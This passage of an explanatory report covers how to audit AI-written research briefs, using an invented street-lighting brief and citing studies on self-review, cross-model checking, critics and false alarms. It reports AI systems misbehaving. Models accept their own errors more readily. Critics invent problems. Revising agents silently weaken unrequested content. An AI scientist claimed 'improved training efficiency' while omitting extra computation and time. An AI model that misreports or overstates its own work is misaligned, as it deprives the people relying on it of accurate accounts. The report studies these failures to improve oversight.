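Song, the only author, discloses these problems. Song also applied the comparison to an older public dataset of errors in model responses, where a mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by the model that wrote the responses. The margin of error included zero. The models in that dataset date from early 2024, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the main one.

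### Models checking their own answers

Two other studies compare self-review with review by other models on tasks with a single correct answer. In Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families solved problems and judged whether solutions were correct. The nine sets of problems included Sudoku, logic puzzles, mathematics and multiple-choice questions on general and scientific knowledge. The study measures the benefit of a check as:

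gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers a verifier accepts are correct, the verifier's gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from another model family. The more closely a verifier's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. The newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 answers and 73% of the DeepSeek answers.

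The direction of this result probably carries over to briefs, but the size may not. Gains were smaller for factual questions than for mathematics and logic, because checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as answering the question. A reviewer that receives only the text of the brief has to rely on memory, while one that can open the cited energy report does not.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fresh session alone may not be enough. Jin and colleagues gave six small open models questions about medical images, then asked the same models in a new session whether the answers were correct. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. To test whether the models were equally lenient with other models' errors, they had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept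 its own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

Even when the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. So if an auditor looks for gaps by running a second search without seeing the brief, but uses the same model that did the first search, that model may well misread the same document in the same way.

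Asking a narrower question helped more than hiding the answer. Jin and colleagues' method finds the visual detail that separates the proposed answer from an alternative, then has the model examine that detail in a session that contains neither answer. The resulting evidence is then used to choose between the two. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that hid the answer. For claim 14, the equivalent would be to ask "What does the 60% in this report measure?" instead of "Is this claim correct?"

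The models in this study have at most about eight billion parameters, and reading a medical scan is very different from reading a council paper, so the study's rates shouldn't be applied to current research assistants. However, its test of whether models favour their own errors is more careful than Song's, because it uses mistakes that the models really made and compares each model's leniency towards its own errors with its leniency towards errors in general.

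### A different model or a better one

When both options are available, a more accurate reviewer may be worth more than a more different one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

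both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from shared errors. In tests of 15 open models, choosing a partner from another family lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. The comparison below starts with two models that each accept 30% of false claims, and shows the effect of either lowering ρ by that amount or keeping ρ the same and choosing a partner that makes half as many errors.

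| Second model | p₁ | p₂ | ρ | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 30% | 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| Another family, equally accurate | 30% | 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| Same family, half as many errors | 30% | 15% | 0.36 | 10.4% |

The measured effect of changing family was smaller still. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity in two ways. With one method, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With the other, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the mixed pairs did slightly worse. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which used estimation questions, found that models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than other pairs.

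These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found a clear advantage for verifiers from another model family. The tasks explain part of the difference. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models to judge fixed claims that neither had written, so their results don't measure any tendency of a model to favour its own work. That tendency could affect an audit, where one of the models wrote the brief.

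A reasonable default is therefore a new session of the most capable model available from another developer, with access to the sources. If the only outside model is much weaker than the one that wrote the brief, Song's results give no reason to prefer it to a new session of the original model. An auditor who can afford two reviews could get one from each model or both from the stronger one, since the evidence doesn't clearly favour either option.

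The auditor should pool the flags from several reviewers, because a majority vote would discard an error that only one of them found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. However, pooling also keeps every reviewer's false alarms.

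### Cross-model review in use

Some products already include a cross-model review. In Critique, an option in Microsoft's Researcher agent, a GPT model writes the report and a Claude model checks and improves it before delivery, according to Microsoft's help page. The Microsoft blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports a gain of 7.0 points on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. That gain is over another company's published score, so it doesn't show how much Claude's review contributed.

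*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a more detailed example. It uses a set of AI agents to carry out a meta-analysis, combining the results of many experiments on how well people and AI work together. GPT-6.1 Sol screens the titles and abstracts of papers, and GPT-6 Astra reads those that pass and extracts the data. By late October 2026, the agents had screened 15,495 records, passed 2,403 and included 420 papers in the meta-analysis.

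Claude Fable 5.1 then audits the GPT models' work. At each of three stages, it draws a random sample of 30 papers and rechecks the decisions.

| Stage | Result of the audit | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Screening abstracts | 90% agreement | The disagreements were borderline cases. |
| Reading full papers | 83% agreement | The auditor couldn't open the papers in question. |
| Extracting figures | No incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size found | None needed |

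Auditing a random sample takes far less work than repeating the whole job, and separate results for each stage show where the disagreements arise. But the percentages don't measure how often the GPT models were right. In a sample of 30 papers, 83% agreement means five disagreements, and all five arose because Claude couldn't read the paper. A paper that the auditor can't read should count as "not checked", like a blocked link in a citation check.

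The 90% agreement is less impressive given that the screening agent rejected about 84% of all records. An auditor that rejected every paper without reading it would have agreed with about 84% of the decisions. A sample of 30 would contain only about five accepted papers, too few to show much about either kind of mistake. Finding no wrong figures in 30 papers is better evidence, but even if the auditor caught every error, up to about 10% of papers could still contain a wrong figure.

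### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

Two models can agree because both are right or because both are wrong. Suppose two models each make 100 yes-or-no decisions and get 90 right.

| How their errors relate | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 1 | 82% |
| Exactly the same errors | 90 | 10 | 100% |

The second pair agrees more often, but its agreement is less trustworthy because it agrees on ten wrong decisions, compared with one for the independent pair. An auditor can't tell from a high rate of agreement which kind of pair they have. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about their own audit and warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

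Adding more models gives less reassurance than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one short text supported another, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to checking a claim against its source. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and a standard formula converts that into the number of independent judges who would provide as much information:

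9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 pairs of texts, and about 9% of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of those errors are debatable. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old.

An auditor can catch some errors that two models share by asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues did this with pairs such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because the statements can't both be true. The auditor can detect this without knowing which statement is right. For the invented brief, the auditor could ask each model whether the supplier's quotation is for more than $2 million, then ask in a new session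 whether it is for $2 million or less.

This test misses consistent errors. After correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", it revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. In the rest, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks the same as agreement on the right answer.

Models can also agree because they have the same incomplete evidence. If both receive only the 2016 lighting guidance, both will correctly report that it supports claim 22, and neither will mention the 2024 edition. The audit should record this result as "two models found no error", along with the documents the models read, so that nobody mistakes it for proof that the claim is true.

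## Adversarial review, false alarms and disputed findings

A second reviewer's findings depend on its instructions as well as on the model. In an ordinary review, the model assesses the brief and may conclude that it is fine. In an adversarial review, the auditor tells the model to look for reasons the brief is wrong. The model may then search harder, but it may also raise baseless objections because reporting no errors starts to look like failing the task. The audit therefore has to separate real errors from false alarms before anyone changes the text.

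### What the instruction should say

An ordinary instruction might read "Assess whether this brief is accurate and complete." An adversarial one for the invented street-lighting brief could read:

> For each claim, look for the strongest reason it might be wrong. Report an objection only if you can quote both the sentence you object to and a passage that counts against it, and say where the passage is. If you find no such passage, write "no objection found", which is an acceptable answer.

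The last two sentences give the model a way to finish the job without objecting. The quotations give the auditor something to check.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used a similar format for AI reviews of scientific papers. The model had to make one main point in each criticism, support it with quotations from the paper, its code or outside references, and comment on each quotation. It could make at most five criticisms per paper.

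A critic that objects that something is missing has no passage to quote, so it should list the terms it searched for and the sections it read. *TADDLE* (2026), a system for detecting poor AI-written peer reviews, labels a reviewer's false claim that a paper lacks something as a factual error, and requires a check of the full text before applying that label. It has separate labels for criticism without evidence and for criticism too vague to act on. All three labels would also suit a critic's objections to a brief.

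An instruction to check a brief shouldn't also ask the model to rewrite it. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models asked to explain and fix code tended to assume it had defects, and changed code that was already correct. One of the paper's alternative prompts doesn't ask for a fix. The model lists what the code has to do, then checks the code against each item. For a brief, the model would check each part of a sentence without changing the wording.

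### Why critics raise false alarms

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a critic model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the contractors would rate highly. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

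CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial points than the contractors. A longer list of objections is more likely to include the real error, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total:

total = predicted rating + λ × number of comments

The predicted rating estimates how contractors would score the critique. A higher λ selects longer critiques, which report more real errors and more false ones. Rewarding a critic only for the number of its objections is like setting λ so high that the predicted rating no longer affects which critique is selected.

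In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When CriticGPT objected to an answer, people who read the objection found a serious problem in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for a second contractor working without a critique. The critic helped, but about three quarters of its objections didn't lead to a serious problem.

More demanding prompts can also increase false alarms. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs in one test set when asked only for a verdict, and none when it also had to explain its answer. But the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

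*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a replication from November 2026, found a much smaller effect. It tested six reviewers on programs whose labels its authors had checked. Asking for explanations and fixes raised the share of correct programs rejected from 3.7% to 5.9%, and lowered the share of faulty programs accepted only from 1.0% to 0.8%. In the original study, wrongful rejections had risen by an average of 18.8 percentage points. On that study's programs, the six reviewers' rate rose by 5.4 points, so most of the difference between the studies seems to come from the reviewers. Bad labels explain some of the rest, because some programs labelled correct were faulty and a reviewer could be right to reject them.

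### How many false alarms to accept

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later code reviewer that checks all code changes at OpenAI. They chose to let it miss some errors in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. They judge a flag by its expected value:

value = P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

A flag is worth raising if P is greater than (V + F) / (S + F), where P is the chance that the flag is right, S is what a correct flag saves, V is the effort of checking the flag, and F is the extra loss from a false alarm.

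Suppose a council official needs 10 minutes to check a flag and loses another five if it is false. A correct flag on the price of the new lights might save five hours of rework, while one on a clumsy phrase might save 12 minutes.

Price: (10 + 5) / (300 + 5) ≈ 5%

Phrase: (10 + 5) / (12 + 5) ≈ 88%

An auditor could set a different confidence threshold for each level of importance. It makes sense to report even a doubtful objection to an important detail, such as a price, but only a near-certain objection to a minor one, such as a phrase. Trębacz and colleagues adjust how much is reported through instructions, which range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

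Better information can reduce both missed problems and false alarms. When GPT-5 could search the whole code repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Access to the cited sources would probably help a critic of research briefs in the same way. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments, but that figure doesn't measure precision, since people can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

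### Telling a model to verify

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) compared an ordinary review instruction with an instruction to verify. The study used 145 errors planted in 55 manuscripts that had been submitted to a machine-learning conference. Automated checks and a review of the errors showed that a reviewer could detect them. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the manuscripts with and without their figures.

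With the ordinary instruction, the models found 12.1% of the errors. The rates varied widely by kind of error.

| Kind of error | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim, such as calling a result significant at p = 0.08 | 28% | 17% | 67% | 71% |
| Number in the abstract or introduction that contradicts the results | 1% | 3% | 36% | 20% |
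| Reversed trend, such as "accuracy falls" when the tables show it rising | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A reader can spot an invalid statistical claim in a single sentence, but finding the other two kinds of error requires comparing distant passages. Neither model reliably checked any of the purely visual errors against its figure, and the models found fewer errors overall when they had the figures.

The verification instruction told the models to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and check that each reference to a figure or table matched its content. Detection rose to 22.2%.

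| Model and input | Ordinary instruction | Verification instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen, with figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral, with figures | 14% | 25% |

This is good evidence for telling a reviewer which comparisons to make. It is weaker evidence about hostile instructions, because Alharbi asked the models to verify the manuscripts, not to refute them.

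The study also can't show how many extra false alarms the instruction caused, because the models received it only with the altered manuscripts and nobody counted their mistaken flags. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had never received, so invention was clearly a problem. One model, Pixtral-Large, proposed the errors, reviewed the manuscripts and judged whether reviews had found the errors. Its judgments matched human ones in 92.1% of the 63 cases checked.

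Both models are old, so their low detection rates are a poor guide to how well current AI reviewers find errors. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors in Litvak's psychology papers. The gain from the instruction is more useful.

### How often experts accept AI criticisms

The best evidence on false alarms comes from the peer-review study by Kim and colleagues, published in May 2026. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI models wrote the rest. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the importance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and judged whether those with at least some importance had enough evidence.

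| Reviewer | Correct | Average importance | Enough evidence | Correct, highly important and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

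Between 14% and 18% of the AI criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% for the best human reviewer, but the correct AI criticisms tended to matter more. No human reviewer had raised anything matching about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82% of these were correct, which supports keeping flags that only one reviewer raised.

The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms each, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged nearly nine, which complicates the comparison. Kim and colleagues regard this as a stricter test for the AI reviewers, but the limit could also have helped them by letting them leave out minor points. The experts' verdicts also aren't entirely reliable. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because most criticisms were correct.

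Later results from the same group show that more comments don't always bring more false alarms. A model judged these reviews by the same three standards. When the limit rose from five criticisms to 15, GPT-5.4 went from 3.6 criticisms per paper to 7.4, and the share that met all three standards stayed around 95%. But when Claude Opus 4.7 had no limit, in a different review program, it made 18.6 comments per paper and 58% met the standards, compared with 71% when it was limited to five. It covered almost the same share of the human reviewers' best points, 41% without the limit and 39% with it.

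The scientists' written comments show what the false alarms look like. Three complaints account for more than half of the 260 comments on weaknesses:

- **The reviewer didn't know what is normal in the field (54 comments).** GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, but the laboratory, CERN, normally keeps that material internal.
- **The demand was too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46 comments).** A critic of the council's brief might object that it has no forecast of electricity prices for 2050.
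- **The "missing" content was there (37 comments).** Claude Opus 4.5 said that a paper on air pollution hadn't corrected for a known bias, but the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

The third kind is the easiest to catch. If a critic says that the invented brief never gives the number of street lights, a text search will find the number in claim 3. Catching the other two kinds requires someone who knows the subject.

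### One critic or a debate

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers over several turns and a judge decides between them. Each model can answer the other's objections, whereas a single critic makes its objection and stops. McAleese and colleagues thought a single critique might be much weaker than a debate, but earlier debate experiments had mostly used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judges hadn't read.

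Later tests have used "debate" more loosely, to describe models that read each other's answers and may revise their own. The results are mixed. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, summarises one comparison on 4,181 mathematics problems. A dedicated reviewer had 86% precision, compared with 64% for open discussion among models, but discussion produced better final answers. The reviewer's criticisms were less likely to change the final answer.

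*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that when a model rejected a wrong answer during debate or self-correction, it usually replaced it with another wrong one. Tanveer reports that this happened 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and test.

These tasks had single correct answers, so we can't tell from them which method suits a brief. Debating all 40 claims would also take far more work than one critique. A sensible compromise is to have one critic review the whole brief and a second model answer only the objections to important claims. The judge needs the sources, because otherwise the more persuasive model could win with weaker evidence.

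### Settling a disputed finding

Huang and colleagues developed a procedure for disputes like these while building DeepFact-Bench. They call it Audit-then-Score, and it works as follows.

1. Every claim has a current verdict and a written reason for it.
2. A challenger, usually a model, checks the claim. If it disagrees with the verdict, it must submit a new verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, either a person or another model, compares the new reason with the existing one.
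4. If the new reason is stronger, it replaces the old one along with the verdict. Otherwise the record stays as it was.
5. Only then does the challenger get a score, based on the updated record.

Because scoring comes last, a challenger doesn't lose marks for correcting a mistake in the answer key, and it gains nothing from an objection that the auditor rejects.

Suppose a critic says that claim 6 of the invented brief, on the height of the lamp posts, is outdated because its source is a 1994 survey. The existing reason is that lamp posts stay the same height unless someone replaces them. The survey's age doesn't undermine that reason, so the auditor rejects the challenge. If the critic returns with a contract showing that the town replaced half its posts with six-metre ones in 2015, the auditor accepts the challenge.

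To test the procedure, Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among those they gave to PhD-level specialists. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of these claims right, although they reported high confidence. They then audited the verdicts of three AI checkers, each stronger than the last, ending with the DeepFact-Eval verifier running on GPT-5. The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round, about 85% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

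Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, because the researchers had falsified 120 of the 143 claims. The specialists' first score means that they accepted at least 33 of the 120 false claims. Their final score is only seven points better than rejecting everything, and it doesn't show how many true claims they wrongly rejected.

Huang and colleagues also report how the specialists responded to the checkers. The percentages match the first audit round, and the counts can be calculated from them.

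| Specialist alone | AI checker | Specialist after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right: corrected | 32 (22.4%) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong: unmoved | 8 (5.6%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |
| Right | Wrong | Right: resisted the checker | 19 (13.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong: misled | 4 (2.8%) |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |

The specialists accepted the correction in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the checker was right. They kept the right answer in 19 of the 23 cases where the checker was wrong. The audit fixed none of the cases where both were wrong. The specialists' accuracy after the round was higher than both their original score and the checker's 73%, so they weren't simply copying the checker's answers.

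The researchers then had the AI checkers audit each other. Every pairing was more accurate than the audited checker alone. A weaker checker auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse, which suggests that accuracy depended more on the evidence the two had found than on the auditor's judgment. If so, searching again may do more to resolve a disputed finding than using a better auditor.

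A stricter rule, under which a verdict changed only if a human and an AI auditor both agreed, made little difference. It raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second round and lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

### Help from the models, or just more time?

The checkers may not account for all of the specialists' improvement. The specialists also saw the same claims again in each round, and the three audit rounds took about half as much time as the original labelling. Huang and colleagues describe no comparison group that spent this extra time on the claims without AI verdicts. The strongest checker also came last, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of a third round of review.

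The first-round table is weak evidence about whether extra time alone helped the specialists. If it had, they might have corrected some of the 16 claims that the checker also got wrong, and they corrected none. But they had work to do on only 361 of the 621 claims in that round, presumably those where the checker disagreed with them, so they may never have looked again at claims where it agreed with their mistake. Claims that both a specialist and a model get wrong are also likely to be harder than average.

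The 32 corrections suggest that the checkers helped, since the specialists usually moved towards a right answer and seldom towards a wrong one. But the checkers could have helped either by supplying evidence or just by showing which claims deserved another look. Separating these effects would take three groups with equal time: one that rechecks its work unaided, one that learns only which claims are in dispute, and one that sees the verdicts and evidence. Until someone runs that experiment, it isn't safe to credit the models with the whole 30-point gain.

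### Revising without adding errors

Even a good set of flags can make a brief worse if the assistant acts on all of them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) sets out how errors change when a model rewrites flagged claims. If E claims are wrong and C are correct, the number wrong afterwards is:

wrong afterwards = E × (1 − recall × r) + C × f × b

Here r is the chance that a rewrite fixes a flagged error, f is the share of correct claims that the check flags, and b is the chance that rewriting a correct claim makes it wrong.

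Take the check from the first section, which found six of the invented brief's eight errors and wrongly flagged six of its 32 correct claims. If r and b are both 50%:

8 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.5) + 32 × (6/32) × 0.5 = 5 + 3 = 8

The brief would still have eight errors, three of them new. If someone first removed five of the six false alarms, it would have an average of 5.5 errors. If the flags also gave the correct figure, and that raised r to 90%, about three errors would remain.

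A 50% repair rate is realistic for some tasks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten AI agents checked their own work on computer tasks. About 93% of the errors they flagged were real, but they fixed only 49% of the real ones.

Tanveer shows that false alarms can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems, then reviewed its own solutions and rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers. When told to revise those 18, it kept 15 and changed three, all to wrong answers. A model that followed every instruction to revise might have made more of the correct answers wrong. A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected only one correct answer, although 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances.

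Deep research agents also damage text that nobody asked them to change. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to revise their own reports. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes, but when asked to add or correct one piece of content, they weakened or removed an average of 31% of the points a report had previously covered. For OpenAI's agent, which ran on o4-mini, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a separate model revised that agent's reports, it weakened or removed 11% of the points previously covered, compared with 30% when the agent did the revision itself, but citation support fell even further.

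Four rules follow for the invented brief.

1. **Confirm the flag before changing the text.** Someone, or a verifier in a separate session, opens the source and checks the quoted passage. For claim 14, the source is the neighbouring town's energy report.
2. **Make the smallest correction.** The auditor asks for one replacement sentence, not a new draft: "A neighbouring town cut its street-lighting electricity by 38% after replacing 60% of its lamps with LEDs." Ordinary software puts the sentence into the brief and compares the two versions, so that any other change shows up.
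3. **Check the new sentence.** It goes through the same source, date and contradiction checks as the old one. So does any claim that relied on the old figure, such as a forecast of the town's own savings.
4. **Pass unresolved disputes to the human reviewer.** The text stays as it was, with a note that gives both reasons and their evidence.

Like a citation verdict, the note in the fourth rule should distinguish a confirmed error from a claim that nobody could check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited the records of AI research systems using a measure that combines the two. One system scored 100%, the worst possible result, on whether the code it ran matched the method it described. The auditors confirmed no mismatches, but there were 16 claims they couldn't verify. If the critic of claim 6 finds an invoice for new lamp posts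 that doesn't give their height, the note should say that the height is unconfirmed, not that the brief is wrong, and an official can send someone to measure a post.

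## What the human reviewer receives and how it changes the review

Confirmed errors and open disputes go to the council official who has to recommend for or against the new street lights. That official may have two hours and won't open every source. In interviews for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), even peer reviewers of scientific papers said they checked only selected citations, partly for lack of time. The audit report therefore has to direct the official to the right passages without implying that everything else is fine.

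### The audit report

Each entry in the audit report covers one claim or two contradictory claims. It gives the verdict, the passage the verdict is based on, the date of the source and the next step. Claims that could change the decision come first. Here is part of the report for the invented brief.

| Claim | Verdict | Passage behind the verdict | Source date | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 36: the new lights cost $2.1 million, or $1.5 million | The claims contradict each other | A note in the budget paper says that installation is extra | May and April 2026 | Approve the new wording |
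| 14: a neighbouring town cut its electricity use by 60% | The cited source contradicts the claim | "Electricity use fell by 38%" | 2025 | Approve the new sentence |
| 22: guidance recommends full brightness all night | Superseded source | The 2024 edition recommends dimming after midnight | 2016 | Correct, then recheck the savings |
| 9: most residents want the new lights | Unsourced, and a wider search was inconclusive | 61% in favour, but from only 140 replies | None cited | Delete, or survey residents |
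| 6: most lamp posts are eight metres tall | Disputed | The survey gives eight metres; an invoice for newer posts gives no height | 1994 | Measure a post |
| 3: the town has 4,200 street lights | The cited source supports the claim | The total in the asset register | March 2026 | None |

Claims that passed need a passage too, so that the official can check a pass as quickly as a flag. The report also needs a list of what nobody checked:

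> Three sources were not checked. The journal article cited for claim 19 is behind a paywall, the police accident records returned an error, and nobody searched the council's existing maintenance contracts.

Without this list, reviewers may take the absence of a comment as approval. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a tool for highlighting doubtful passages, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues interviewed four people who act on audits of AI systems. The interviewees wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce its findings.

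It helps to put the strongest passage first and let the reader continue down a ranked list. In a user study from *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people verified claims successfully 94% of the time with a ranked list and 74% of the time with a fixed selection of evidence, which often left out something they needed.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

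Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that tracing claims is becoming the laborious part of research, because an agent can write a report in minutes but a careful reader still has to find which passage supports each sentence. They call an agent auditable if a reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, without rerunning experiments or reconstructing the reasoning from logs. They propose four measures.

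| Measure | Definition | In the invented brief |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims | At most 39 of 40, because claim 9 has no source |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim / all citations | Claim 14's citation fails |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the brief reports / all such conflicts | 0 of 1, if the two prices are the only conflict |
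| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | 10 minutes a claim would mean 400 minutes in all |

The paths run from sources through reasoning steps to claims, and each link has a label such as "supports" or "contradicts". In the invented brief, claim 40 is about when the lights would pay for themselves, so it would link back to the price and to the yearly saving in claim 38. If someone corrected claim 38, software could immediately flag claim 40 for rechecking.

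A log of actions lists the searches, the pages opened and the code that ran, but it doesn't connect any of them to a sentence. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. It was trying to train a neural network with fewer computing resources. Its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, but accuracy rose, and the paper reported "improved training efficiency". The logs showed what had run, but independent evaluators needed hours to work out how the conclusion came to omit the extra computation and time.

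The case for links is sensible, but it rests on argument and on failures documented by others, not on a test of whether people verify linked claims faster. The links can also be wrong. If a model writes them, or scores how well a passage supports a claim, it can make the same errors as citation judges. A recorded reasoning step is only the model's account of why it wrote a sentence. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources in a path, but this could mislead, since a path with one step may end in a 300-page report. An auditor should also keep the log, because the links usually don't show failed searches.

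### Faults that appear only in the research record

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* examined six agents' plans, searches and notes, as well as their final reports, on 100 questions. The researchers chose 75 of the questions because two other agents had done badly on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer.

| Fault | What the brief shows | What the record adds | How common |
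|---|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | The citation doesn't support the claim | Another page that the agent retrieved does | 7–21% of claims |
| Fabrication | The claim lacks support | Nothing that the agent retrieved supports it | 10–15% of claims |
| Neglected restriction | The answer may ignore part of the request | No step in the plan dealt with that part | 4–28% of restrictions |
| Ignored evidence | Nothing | The agent retrieved relevant passages and didn't use them | Penalty of 0.10–0.48, where 1 is worst |
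| Propagated error | Nothing | A later step builds on an earlier false statement | 0.2–1.8% of actions |

Someone with the brief, its sources and the request could notice a misattribution, a fabrication or a neglected restriction, although the record makes these errors easier to tell apart. Ignored evidence and propagated errors leave no visible sign. The assistant ignored evidence, for example, when it read about the town where accidents rose after dimming and left it out of the invented brief.

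The percentages come from difficult questions and don't apply to ordinary briefs. For the commercial agents, the researchers also had to reconstruct the record from what the products show on screen, which may leave out some steps. They name propagation as an important cause of failure, yet it affected fewer than 2% of actions. One early error can ruin a whole report, but the percentage alone doesn't show how often that happened.

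### DiscoveryAgent: auditing with and without the record

DiscoveryAgent, a system from Stanford University, runs data analyses over many rounds. It saves every query, result and code version in an organised record that a separate "audit agent" can search. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much this record helps.

The researchers extracted 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them. They changed numbers and sample sizes, exaggerated effects, removed caveats and described validation that never took place. They repeated this with five different selections of 25 claims. GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. Its F1 was 0.965 with the research record and 0.268 with the report alone.

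A program that flagged all 50 claims would have an F1 of 0.667, far higher than the 0.268 for the auditor without the record. The auditor's flags could still have been better than guesses, because F1 is low when an auditor seldom flags anything, and answering "uncertain" is reasonable when there is nothing to check against. If all its flags were right, it caught about four of the 25 altered claims.

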